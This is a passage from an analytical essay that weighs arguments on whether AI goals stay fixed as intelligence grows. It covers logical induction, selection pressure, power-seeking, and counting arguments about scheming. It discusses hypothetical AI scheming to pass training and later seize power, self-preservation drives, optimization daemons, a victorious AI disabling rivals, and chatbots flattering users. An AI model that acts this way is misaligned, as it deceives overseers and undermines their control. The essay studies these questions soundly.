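So far both agents have known everything that follows from their beliefs, but real reasoners don't. Someone can know all the rules of arithmetic and still not know whether a particular enormous number is prime. Logical induction is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and Taylor uses it as the best available theoretical model of a reasoner with limited resources.

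The algorithm runs a betting market in which computer programs trade shares in statements. A share pays a dollar if its statement is true, and its current price is the algorithm's probability for that statement. A theorem prover runs alongside the market and settles bets as it finds proofs. More and more programs join over time, so some program eventually profits from any pattern the prices have missed. Suppose a share in a statement costs 30 cents and a share in its negation costs 50. A program can buy both for 80 cents, and the pair is worth a dollar because exactly one of the two statements is true. The program's buying pushes the prices up until they add up to a dollar.

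The price of a provable statement goes to 1 and the price of a refutable one goes to 0. But Gödel showed that some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, and their prices can end up at any level consistent with the other prices. One version of the market might settle on 0.3 for such a statement, and another on 0.6. Two excellent reasoners could therefore disagree forever, which counts against the diagonality thesis.

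An agent's opinions about these undecidable statements resemble the values in Bostrom's picture in that proof never overrules them, but the opinions do change. Their prices move as the market incorporates newly found relations between the statements. It is hard to know in advance which statements will turn out to be undecidable, so no one could look at a young market and separate the prices that will converge on the truth from those that no proof will force to move.

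Taylor then imagines adding a symbol for utility to the market's language, so that programs can trade on statements such as "this outcome has utility above 5". As trading continues, the market's estimates of utility will become more consistent and drift towards whatever looks plausible. The agent's goal will have changed, but not to one that every reasoner would agree on.

This is a good model of a person trying to work out what they want, but a poor one of the factory planner, whose rule is to count paperclips. The planner could use a market to estimate how many paperclips a plan would produce, but trading would not change its rule that more are better. Logical induction shows that a powerful reasoner can lack a separate, fixed component for its values, not that every powerful reasoner must lack one.

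Taylor replies that the obvious ways of building a separate component fail, at least in theory. Many theoretical designs search through vast numbers of programs, some of which may be agents with their own aims. For instance, a trader in the market might manipulate prices to affect the real world. Researchers call such programs optimization daemons. They are a serious problem for anyone who wants to give a machine a particular goal, but they are weaker evidence about whether an intelligent agent's goal can last, because a daemon that took over would have its own goal, which might be stable.

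### When the inventory of the world changes

Taylor also responds to Yudkowsky's thought experiment about aliens who pay people to make paperclips. It replaces a strange desire with a strange belief, so it relies on the exchange between beliefs and values that Taylor describes. Taylor largely accepts the thought experiment, but notes that the people in it would keep revising their beliefs about which aliens were honest and what they would accept as a paperclip. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake needn't worry about the aliens' honesty, though it still has to decide what a paperclip is.

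That can become a real difficulty as the agent learns. Its goal is stated in terms of some ontology, meaning an inventory of what exists, and a more intelligent agent will usually replace a crude inventory with a better one. A utility function defined over steel objects says nothing directly about quantum fields. The agent needs a translation $T$ from the new description of the world to the old one, so that it can score a state $s$ as

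$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = U_{\text{old}}(T(s))$$

Suppose the agent has learned chemistry and is comparing two plans. One would make 1,000 steel paperclips, and the other would make 600 steel paperclips and 900 paperclip-shaped molecules too small to hold paper. The second plan wins by 1,500 to 1,000 if the translation counts the molecules, but the first wins by 1,000 to 600 if it doesn't. The original goal doesn't determine which translation is correct, because nobody had thought of such molecules when the agent acquired that goal.

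Taylor thinks no one has found a satisfactory general method for choosing the translation, and would drop this argument if someone did. Taylor also thinks paperclips are a natural thing to care about at roughly human intelligence but less natural above it. If so, how well a goal fits an agent's concepts depends on the agent's intelligence, contrary to the claim that the goal adds no extra difficulty. Humans have a similar problem. Evolution gave people an interest in food and social acceptance long before anyone knew physics, and some people who learn physics come to suspect that morality and free will aren't real.

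Often, though, the translation is easy. People learned that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen and still wanted to drink it. The translation may also add little to the agent's description length, because a superintelligence that can outwit an office manager will already have the manager's concept of a paperclip.

A powerful optimizer has a reason to seek out borderline cases of its goal, such as paperclip-shaped molecules, which need much less material than steel paperclips. An agent that began by wanting paperclips could end up filling space with these molecules, and there may be no clear answer to whether it has kept its old goal or acquired a new one. The claim that goals persist is vague in such cases, but that vagueness gives no reason to expect the agent to end up wanting anything that people would recognize as better.

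### Reflection and symmetry

People's values also seem to change when they think hard about them. Taylor observes that careful thinkers tend to notice when two cases they had treated differently are alike in every way that seems to matter, and they adjust their views. For example, some decide that a perfect computer copy of a person would be conscious too, and others stop believing that their identity depends on keeping the same atoms. Taylor doesn't defend these conclusions, but observes that they are more common among people who have thought about the questions for longer.

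One of Taylor's examples is aversion to risk. Suppose someone wants to maximize the expected utility of their wealth but refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they are. Then the value of an extra dollar to them must fall by at least one eleventh each time their wealth rises by $210. If they became $21,000 richer, it would fall that much 100 times over. An extra dollar would then be worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth to them now, since $(10/11)^{100}$ is about 0.00007. Hardly anyone cares that little about money after gaining $21,000. Many people who see the calculation conclude that they should accept more small bets.

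It is debatable whether such a person has changed their values or found out what those values implied. Taylor finds it hard to describe the change as only updating beliefs while values stay constant. But the people in these examples began with similar human intuitions, and those who choose to spend years on such questions aren't a random sample. A paperclip maximizer would also have less to correct. Its goal already treats every paperclip alike, wherever it is and whoever made it, so an argument from symmetry gives it little reason to start caring about something else.

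Taylor's case is strongest for humans. Brain regions that seem to hold values may also store what a person has learned, and language feeds back into what people do. The philosopher Peter Singer has used arguments to change what many people act on. People can even switch between describing themselves as selfish and as altruistic while behaving in much the same way. If the human brain has no fixed set of values for engineers to copy into a machine, then aligning AI with "human values" needs a different description.

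The AI theorist Wei Dai replied to Taylor that "AI alignment seems as important as ever" as long as mature superintelligences don't all end up with the same values, and only some of those values can be identified with ours or with what ours should be. He added that Yudkowsky had recognized similar complications early on. Yudkowsky once proposed giving an AI the aim of finding out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, which allows for present values to change a good deal.

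Dai's reply is convincing and conflicts with little of what Taylor says. Taylor compares influencing the future to steering a boat in a current, where it is hopeless either to ignore the current or to let the boat drift. Trying to steer would be pointless only if the diagonality thesis were true and all agents came to have the same goals as they grew more intelligent.

### The argument from selection

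Some writers do think that growing intelligence leads all agents to the same goals, and the most influential of them is the philosopher Nick Land. He starts from convergent instrumental goals such as self-preservation, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described as basic drives of almost any advanced AI. Land's blog post "Against Orthogonality" treats these as the only real final goals. The blogger Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes Land's claim that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." Land means that whatever creatures now want for its own sake began as a means to something else.

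Pollack finds this plausible as natural history, since altruism and loyalty may have evolved because they helped to spread genes, but doubts that Land could know there are no purposes beyond nature. Even as natural history, it doesn't support Land's conclusion. Parental love may have begun as a means of passing on genes, but parents now want the good of a particular child for its own sake, and many would give up resources, options and their own lives for it. If means can become ends in this way, agents can come to have many different ends, because there are many different means.

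Land also challenges the story of Gandhi and the pill, in which Gandhi knows what the pill will do to his values. Land imagines a pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee until he has taken it. Land asks whether we trust anything above intelligence to guide our actions, and argues that refusing the pill is self-defeating. One critic answered that Gandhi has more than two options, and could look for a safer way to become more intelligent.

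An agent can also use its present goal to judge the gamble, even if it doesn't know what its new values would be. Suppose the pill would double the number of paperclips a paperclip maximizer could make, but might also remove its interest in making them. If the chance of losing interest is 30%, the agent expects 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 times as many paperclips and should take the pill. If the chance is 60%, it expects 0.8 times as many and should refuse. The agent can make either choice without valuing intelligence for its own sake.

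*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay that draws heavily on Land, offers a more careful version. It concedes that a superintelligence need not be moral by human standards and that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible in principle. But it argues that such a goal would not survive long in a mind that reflects on and improves itself and has rivals. It says that among such agents, those whose goals favour intelligence, keeping options open and a richer understanding of the world have "a systematic Darwinian advantage".

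The proposed advantage comes from avoiding the effort of keeping a crude goal. A paperclip maximizer has to preserve the concept of a paperclip every time its understanding of physics changes, keep caring about paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Its rivals put that effort into becoming more capable.

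Even a small handicap could be decisive if the competition lasts long enough. Suppose two kinds of AI start with equal resources, and one grows by 10% in each round while the other grows by 9% because it also has a goal to look after. After 100 rounds the first kind has about 2.5 times as much as the second, and after 1,000 rounds it has more than 9,000 times as much. A 5% handicap made little difference in Christiano's model, but that model covers only a single race.

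The essay's evidence that goals change in this way comes mostly from people. Evolution gave them an urge to explore the next valley and to win status, and they now build particle colliders and ruin their lives over chess. This is good evidence that goals can broaden as a mind becomes more capable. It is weaker evidence that goals converge on intelligence, because people's goals have broadened in so many directions, including the essay's own examples of monasteries and Las Vegas.

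### Replies to the selection argument

A paperclip maximizer can pursue intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. Suppose its resources double every year if it reinvests them all. A tonne of steel would make a tonne of paperclips today, but after ten years of reinvestment the agent would have 1,024 tonnes to use. A patient paperclip maximizer will therefore spend those ten years building computers and doing research, just as an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake would. Selection acts on what agents do, so it can't favour one over the other while they behave the same way.

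*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* acknowledges this reply but fairly points out that it leaves open which kind of motivation would hold up better through long reflection and unexpected shocks. The two agents also differ in when they stop. The paperclip maximizer must eventually make some paperclips, and it will fall behind if it still has rivals when it does. So selection favours agents that can put off their rewards for a very long time. But patience is compatible with all sorts of goals, and in a competition that never ended, a perfectly patient paperclip maximizer might never make any paperclips.

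However, the competition might end with one winner. An AI with a crude goal could gain a large enough early lead to disable every rival and then pursue that goal unopposed. The essay calls this possibility the real crux, and answers that a permanent winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch its descendants and anticipate threats that it couldn't fully model. But a winner could use that intelligence to protect a crude goal such as making paperclips. Once there are no rivals, selection between goals stops, unless the winner's copies diverge and begin to compete.

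The essay also argues that it is contradictory for a mind to be reflective enough to conquer the world yet never notice that its goal was an artifact of training. But the mind could easily notice this and not be bothered by it. People who learn why evolution made them attached to their children don't usually see that as a reason to stop being attached.

One commenter on the essay raised a different problem, that competition may not reward intelligence at all. Ants have been very successful without much of it. If small programs could copy themselves using few resources and take useful parts from one another, many simple, varied agents might beat a few brilliant ones. From a single copy, a program that doubles every hour has nearly 17 million copies after a day, while one that doubles once a day has two. The essayist replied that ants aren't competing to rule the universe, and that people could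 change the ants' environment faster than ants can adapt. But people have spent decades fighting bacteria, which keep evolving resistance to new drugs. Whether intelligence or numbers would win probably depends on how many resources copying takes and how well the larger minds can defend theirs, and the selection argument doesn't settle either.

Even if the argument works, it isn't reassuring, because an AI that valued its own intelligence above everything else would have a use for all the matter and energy that people rely on. The author agrees, and told a commenter that he was not arguing that peaceful coexistence was likely.

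### How far power is a shared means

Land's drives are supposed to be useful whatever an agent wants, and Tarsney has worked out how far this is true of power. He defines an agent's power as the range of gambles over final outcomes that it can bring about, and asks what an agent with a random utility function would do. "Random" means only that no outcome gets special treatment in advance, that no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and that the agent is almost certain to care about something.

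If one situation offers every gamble that another offers and at least one more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first, though it may not want the extra gambles. For example, an agent that stays alive can usually get whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. If the first situation extends the range of gambles in every direction, as a general gain in money or energy might, nearly every such agent will choose it.

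Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that, for such choices, no complete ranking by power can predict what a random agent will probably do. His proof compares two kinds of control over ten possible outcomes. With the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. With the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leave the others at 1/12 each.

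| Agent | Ruling out one outcome | Boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 11/12, or about 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/9, or about 0.11 | 3/12, or 0.25 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome wants to rule that outcome out, while an agent that likes only one outcome wants to make that outcome more likely. Neither kind of control is simply more power than the other, so predicting which one an agent will choose requires knowing something about its goals.

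The idea that competition will produce agents whose goal is simply to keep their options open has a problem. Such an agent would constantly have to give up some options for others, and its goal wouldn't determine which. It would need some further standard of what matters. The goal of becoming more intelligent is similarly incomplete if, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, there is no single scale of intelligence.

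Tarsney's results are most useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power would help with almost any goal. These agents would be tempted to seek it unless their prospects were already very good or they stood to lose a great deal by trying. In a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other good options, the results are much less useful for prediction. The selection argument requires this second kind of world, since an agent with nearly absolute power has no competitors.

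The results also don't support Land's claim that means turn into ends. Tarsney assumes throughout that each agent is certain its utilities won't change, and his agents seek power because of what they can do with it.

### From evolved minds to designed ones

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also starts from natural selection but reaches nearly the opposite of Land's forecast. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because evolution shaped knowledge and values together. A bitter taste, for instance, is both a warning about poison and a reason to spit. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection by rejecting a bad move before it can kill the animal. An animal has many of these selectors, which often conflict, and nothing in the animal combines them into a single utility.

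The paper claims that intelligence couldn't work without such built-in values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of about 60 turns could go some $30^{60}$ ways, roughly $4 \times 10^{88}$, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world is harder still, because there is no limit to what could happen next. An agent that first built a neutral model of everything and then checked every plan against one goal would never act. Values solve this by picking out what is relevant. On this view, a machine that cared only about paperclips would be either hopelessly slow or too inflexible to outwit anyone.

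Any intelligent agent needs some way of ignoring nearly everything, but it need not be an animal's way or a humane one. Chess programs handle the $10^{88}$ games by learning which positions tend to lead to a win, and what they learn to detect is useful for little besides winning at chess. A machine with the goal of making paperclips could likewise learn to detect whatever tends to lead to paperclips. The argument gives good reason to expect an agent's goals to shape what it knows and how it thinks, which supports Taylor's doubts about separate components, but it doesn't show that only certain goals can do this.

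The paper also argues that an agent could never eliminate every possible obstacle to making paperclips, because there are endlessly many. Replacing wooden parts with metal to stop termites, for example, would lead to rust. That is true, but an agent could be formidable without eliminating every obstacle, just as companies pursue profit quite effectively without planning for every unlikely disaster.

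*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that AI systems have no drive to survive or dominate, because they don't have to maintain themselves and didn't evolve in competition for food and mates. It separately argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values from the same texts that give them their knowledge. In its example, a language model asked to maximize paperclip production would never propose using human flesh, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

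The second claim is about where particular systems get their values, and it may be largely right about text that a model produces by imitating people. But it implies that the model's values depend on its training texts, not on its intelligence. A model that learned from different texts, or was trained further with a badly chosen reward, could have different values and be just as capable. The paper itself warns that systems trained to maximize a measure will exploit loopholes in it. Its case for the good behaviour of language models is theoretical, and it reports no experiments of its own.

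The first claim depends on what determines which agents survive. Animals had to outlive their rivals, and Land and his followers expect AI systems to face something similar. The paper replies that people select AI systems for being useful, which favours submissive machines over domineering ones and has already produced chatbots that flatter their users too much. Both sides apply the same reasoning to different environments. As long as developers and customers decide which systems survive, selection favours systems that please them, or at least appear to. If AI systems came to compete for computing power and energy with nobody choosing between them, the same reasoning implies that selection would favour systems that are good at getting and keeping those resources, whatever else they wanted.

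## Does the number of possible goals tell us which are likely?

We can't predict which goals selection will favour without knowing who or what decides which AI systems survive. Some people try to do without this knowledge by arguing that nearly all possible goals would be bad for people, so an AI will probably end up with a bad one. Any inference from "there are more possible systems of this kind" to "we will probably get one of this kind" is called a counting argument.

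### The size of mind design space

Mind design space is the set of all possible minds, whether or not anybody could build them. In 2008, Yudkowsky considered only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. There are about $2^{1,000,000,000,000}$ such specifications, a number with about 300 billion digits. He reasoned that a claim that all these minds have some property has that many chances to be false, since one exception refutes it, and a claim that at least one mind has the property has as many chances to be true. He therefore advised against claims about what all minds or no minds do.

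These chances aren't independent, so a large number of them may not be enough. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The trillion-bit space contains a vast number of programs that might be tried for this task, and they all fail for the same reason. Yudkowsky limited the argument to logically consistent properties, but we can't tell from the size of the space which properties those are. In a later version with a million bits, he acknowledged that the argument is generic and applies equally well to any property of a mind. He valued it mainly for discouraging people from thinking of AIs as a foreign tribe with peculiar customs. The plan-search argument, which is specifically about goals, supports the existence claim better.

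Even where the argument from size works, it supports only claims about what is possible. Suppose there are $2^{1,000,000}$ possible minds, and only one in $2^{1,000}$ of them is friendly to people. There are then $2^{999,000}$ friendly minds, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But if a mind were drawn at random, with every mind equally likely, the chance of getting a friendly one would be about 1 in $10^{301}$. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* suggests that designers who dislike a property that most minds have may be able to find an unusual design without it. To argue that a friendly AI is unlikely, a pessimist needs the claim about the random draw and some reason to think that developing an AI resembles such a draw.

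### From possible goals to random goals

Both claims appear in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group he co-founded. The paper's orthogonality thesis is the existence claim. A separate thesis, the complexity of value, holds that what people want, even when idealized, takes a long description. Yudkowsky infers that a superintelligence "with a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing that people find worthwhile, because it would be unlikely to want, by chance, a diverse civilization of beings with interesting lives.

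Yudkowsky adds that getting a goal almost right may not help. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly doesn't reach a person who is 90% similar to the one they wanted. He imagines aliens who share nearly all human values but get bored less easily. They might use most of their computing power to replay one perfect experience with slightly different pixel colours each time.

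The inference applies only if a utility function is chosen at random, and the text doesn't claim that anyone will choose one that way. Its stated concern is that nobody knows how to create a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences. That is a serious problem, but being unable to choose an AI's goals doesn't make all possible goals equally likely. A beginner at darts can't choose where a dart will land, yet most of the darts land closer to the board than to the opposite wall.

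By 2025, Yudkowsky had dropped the condition. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". The blogger SE Gyges quotes this sentence in *Counting Arguments and AI* and traces it back through the 2013 text to the trillion-bit space of 2008. Gyges argues that "vanishingly unlikely" makes sense only as a comparison between the sizes of two sets, and that a counting intuition has always been the core of MIRI's case.

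The book's website adds an argument about training to the comparison of sizes. One page, on why training may not instil the intended goal, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, or about smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely it would have a collection of such drives. All of these drives lead to a red barn in training, but they lead to different results elsewhere. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* applies similar reasoning to kindness. An AI might grant every wish until someone wishes for humanity's destruction, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that caring about humans in the right way is "a small, narrow target".

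Yudkowsky and Soares also separate this from the orthogonality thesis. According to the website's page on orthogonality, the thesis doesn't cover how hard it is to create an AI with a particular goal, and any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. They think gradient descent makes only complex, weird and unintended preferences especially easy to instil. This is a claim about training, so evidence about training could support or refute it. The phrase "no matter how it was trained" is harder to defend, because it makes such evidence irrelevant.

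### Bertrand's problem

The claim that a random goal would probably be bad requires a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each part of the space of possible goals. The word "random" doesn't supply one, even if it means giving everything equal weight. The nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand devised a problem that shows why.

Suppose an equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners on the circle. If a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is chosen at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of the triangle? Each side passes the centre at a distance of 1/2, so a chord is longer than a side if it passes closer than that.

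| How to choose the chord | When it is longer than a side | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the rim and join them | With one corner of the triangle at the first point, the corners cut the rim into three equal arcs, and the second point must fall on the arc opposite | 1/3 |
| Pick a random radius and a random point along it, then draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius | The point must lie in the half of the radius nearer the centre | 1/2 |
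| Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint | The point must lie inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

Each method spreads probability evenly over some set of possibilities, and all three choose from the same chords. The question has no answer until we specify how the chord is made. For example, if a machine spins a pointer twice and joins the two points on the circle where it stops, the answer is 1/3.

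Goals raise the same difficulty. Suppose training will give an AI the goal of either helping people or making paperclips. If we treat every possible goal as equally likely, the chance we assign to helping depends on how finely we divide the goals, even though the AI and its training stay the same. It is 1 in 2 if we count two goals, 1 in 10 if we distinguish paperclips of nine colours, and 90 in 99 if we also distinguish 90 ways of helping people.

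A count is only half of what a forecast needs. If $N$ is the number of possible goals of a given kind, and $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of each one, then

$$\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})} = \frac{N_{\text{bad}}}{N_{\text{good}}} \times \frac{\bar{p}_{\text{bad}}}{\bar{p}_{\text{good}}}$$

The likelihood of a group of goals depends on both how many goals it contains and how likely each one is on average. Suppose bad goals outnumber good ones by a million to one. If training makes the average good goal ten million times as likely as the average bad one, a good goal is still ten times as likely overall. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a project that forecasts how advanced AI might develop, considers both factors. It sorts possible AI goals into groups and notes that the vast majority belong under "other", but that for most specific goals in that group, it is hard to tell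 a plausible story about why an AI would develop them. If a million such goals each had a one in a billion chance, their combined chance would be 0.1%, but at one in ten million each, it would be 10%.

People who make claims about random goals do sometimes name a measure. *random utility function*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests drawing computer programs with the $2^{-K}$ weighting by description length. In the earlier made-up example, where the goal of making paperclips took 1,000 bits and a humane goal took 10,000, paperclips would get $2^{9,000}$ times as much weight.

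With this measure, the claim that a random goal would be worthless to people is very plausible. But the choice of measure needs a defence too. The entry suggests amending the measure so that extremely simple programs don't get almost all the weight. A goal's description length also depends on the language used to describe it. In a language with a short expression for "what these people want", a goal that refers to people's wishes could be short even though the wishes are complicated. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that pointing an AI at human preferences would be easier than listing them all, though they think it is still far beyond current techniques.

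### A parody about addition

The most detailed dispute about counting concerns scheming, in which an AI performs well in training so that it can gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a 25% chance that standard training methods would produce a schemer, if they produced an AI with goals and the sophistication to scheme. One argument in his report is that a model that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips or thumbtacks, it benefits from behaving well until it is free to act. On this argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal, because there are more possible schemers.

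Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope parody this kind of counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on problems it hasn't seen, but a network that only fits its training examples can do almost anything on other problems. More possible networks therefore fail on new problems than succeed. By the same reasoning, we should expect training to produce a network that fails, but trained networks often do well on new problems.

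For example, if the only numbers are 0 and 1, there are four possible addition problems and three possible answers, so there are $3^4 = 81$ ways to assign an answer to each problem. A network that has learned the right answers to three of the problems could still give any of three answers to the fourth, and only one of the three resulting functions is addition.

Belrose and Pope do the same for numbers of up to four digits, using an experiment by Caballero and colleagues. There are 10,000 such numbers, which makes 100 million problems with 19,999 possible answers:

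$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828} \text{ functions}$$

The experimenters trained a network on 992 of these problems. Each problem divides the number of remaining functions by 19,999, which still leaves about $2.75 \times 10^{430,096,561}$ that get all 992 right. If these functions were all equally likely, the network would on average get about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million other problems right. Roughly 1 in $10^{185,000,000}$ of the functions gets more than half of those other problems right. Yet networks trained this way do generalize to new sums.

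According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones, and never worse, if their training settings are scaled to match their width. Counting would suggest the opposite, since larger networks can compute more of the functions that generalize badly.

Networks can compute the bad functions, but ordinary training avoided them in an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, which Belrose and Pope cite. The researchers deliberately rewarded networks for failing on data outside the training set. Bad networks were easy to produce this way. They were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5% on new examples, even though many bad networks lay close to it in the space of possible parameters.

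Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that every possible outcome should get the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The rule works for coins and dice because people make them to be fair. Even for a die, it fails if the outcomes are all the angles at which the die could come to rest, because a die almost never ends up balanced on a corner. The rule can also give any event a 50% chance if someone divides the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

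Belrose and Pope also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the principle of indifference only to whatever explains the other variables. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The chance that a cube's side is under half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, but 1/8 if all volumes are, since a half-metre cube has an eighth of the volume of a one-metre cube. If a machine sets the length, the length explains the volume, and Huemer's rule gives 1/2. Belrose and Pope argue that the rule would permit counting goals only if an AI's goals explained its behaviour, as they would if it had a separate slot for a goal. They think goals are just a way of describing patterns in behaviour.

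The parody refutes the inference from numbers alone, but it is much weaker evidence that scheming won't happen. Belrose and Pope go too far if they treat it as grounds for their own estimate of 0.1% or less. That estimate has to rest on their other reasons, which include a view that the learning biases of networks count against scheming. The two cases also differ in an important way, because new addition problems expose a network that has learned the wrong function, while new tests of good behaviour might not expose a schemer, which by definition has a motive to pass them.

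### Proteins and other large spaces

Gyges compares arguments about AI goals with a creationist argument about proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and life mostly uses 20 kinds, so a chain of 100 has $20^{100}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{130}$. Creationists estimate that only a tiny share of amino acid chains do anything useful, sometimes as few as 1 in $10^{77}$ or 1 in $10^{150}$, and conclude that evolution could never have found one.

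Mutations are random, but natural selection keeps the useful ones, so evolution can build a protein in steps. Gyges criticizes the creationist calculation for assuming that evolution must find the whole protein in one draw. Suppose, unrealistically, that just one chain of 100 amino acids works, and that selection could preserve each correct amino acid as soon as it appeared. Trying all 20 kinds at each position would then take 2,000 trials instead of $10^{130}$.

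Useful proteins also tend to resemble one another. The proteins that people use to see red and green are about 96% alike, so making one from the other is far easier than making it from scratch. Selection doesn't move real proteins toward a single target one position at a time, but it can turn one working protein into a similar one that also works.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no system could learn humanlike conversation from data, partly because even a 15-minute conversation has around $10^{270}$ possible situations. Gyges finds the same mistake in this argument. Almost all of those situations are nonsense that no sensible system would consider, and language models now hold such conversations every day.

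The comparison with creationism succeeds against anyone who infers an AI's goals from how many goals are possible. Its weakness is that natural selection acts directly on whether a protein works, so a useless protein can't survive by appearing useful. The two sides disagree about whether training also acts directly on an AI's goals, or only on behaviour that many goals would produce.

Evolution provides an example for each side. It was very good at producing bodies and behaviour that led to offspring, but it didn't make people want as many offspring as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people don't compete frantically to donate to sperm and egg banks. They also asked people online whether they would pay a dollar to have one of their chromosomes placed in each of a million children, which would spread their genes as much as having tens of thousands of children. Only about half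 of more than 1,500 respondents accepted. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking the poll too seriously, but the wider pattern is evidence that a selection process can produce the behaviour it rewards along with a different motive. This evidence comes from only one process, however, and doesn't depend on how many motives are possible.

Gyges therefore overstates the case in saying that counting is the pessimists' only real reason for their forecast. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* reconstructs the book's argument without counting possible goals. The argument's first premise is that current techniques produce a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because AI systems learn human concepts such as honesty from text early on, whereas evolution couldn't make people aim for genetic fitness when they had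 no concept of it. He also objects to treating an AI's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard while ignoring its good behaviour in others.

### What counting can still do

Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he relies less on the strict count than on what he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still earn high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason why training would avoid them. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope reply that one could make the same argument about networks that fail on new problems.

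Before the experiments, it was reasonable for researchers to take the possibility of overfitting seriously and test it. A popular textbook from 2006 illustrated the danger with curves that pass through every data point and go wildly wrong in between. The hazy argument concludes only that a possibility should stay open until there is evidence, and the parody doesn't show that this is a mistake. But the hazy argument gives little help in choosing between a 25% and a 2% chance of scheming.

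In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes defends a different kind of count. He compares the short instruction "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in the computer's memory, with the longer "the goal is helpfulness". The shorter one leaves more bits free, so it has more versions, as shorter programs did in the earlier example with 10-bit strings. This count favours simple functions such as addition, so it no longer implies that networks will fail to add. Another commenter notes that more settings of a network's parameters also compute a simple function than a complex one.

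This repairs the method, but the conclusion now depends on the weights, and a critic in the same discussion asked what counting adds once simplicity determines them. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, one can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though nearly every possible value is wrong. The critic also described an AI that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When the coin was moved in only a couple of per cent of the training rounds, the AI learned to look for it, rather than learning any of the huge number of strange rules that would also have fitted those rounds.

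Byrnes replies that such an AI couldn't have schemed. A system that understands its situation could pass every test in pursuit of almost any goal, so the tests wouldn't narrow down its goal as moving the coin did. He accepts that counting would provide negligible evidence of doom if there were other reasons to rule out this kind of scheming.

Another participant in the discussion argued that the choice of measure hardly matters, because most goals differ from human values on every reasonable measure. This is a better argument than relying on a single measure that treats all goals as equally likely, because human welfare is a specific goal, and a measure defined without reference to people would give it no special weight. But a claim about "most measures" raises Bertrand's problem again, since someone has to decide how to count measures. Almost any measure defined without reference to cats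 also gives little weight to programs that recognize cats, yet developers produce such programs by training networks on labelled pictures of cats. Taking the training data into account doesn't arbitrarily favour one outcome, because the data are part of what produces the system.

The share of good goals also depends on what counts as good. Carlsmith accepts that a superintelligence optimizing the whole future would need almost exactly the right values. He thinks developers should aim instead for AI systems that follow instructions safely and refuse chances to seize power. Many imperfect sets of motives might produce this behavior. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough to use without agreeing with people about every picture. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in systems smarter than humans.

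A more modest approach uses counting only to set the starting odds, then updates them with evidence about training. The starting odds soon stop mattering much. For example, suppose they are a million to one against an AI having friendly goals. Suppose also that a friendly AI would pass every test of its behaviour, while an unfriendly one would pass each test half the time by luck. Each pass then doubles the odds in favour of friendliness, so passing 20 independent tests multiplies them by $2^{20}$, or about a million, and makes them roughly even. After 30 passes, they are about a thousand to one in favour.

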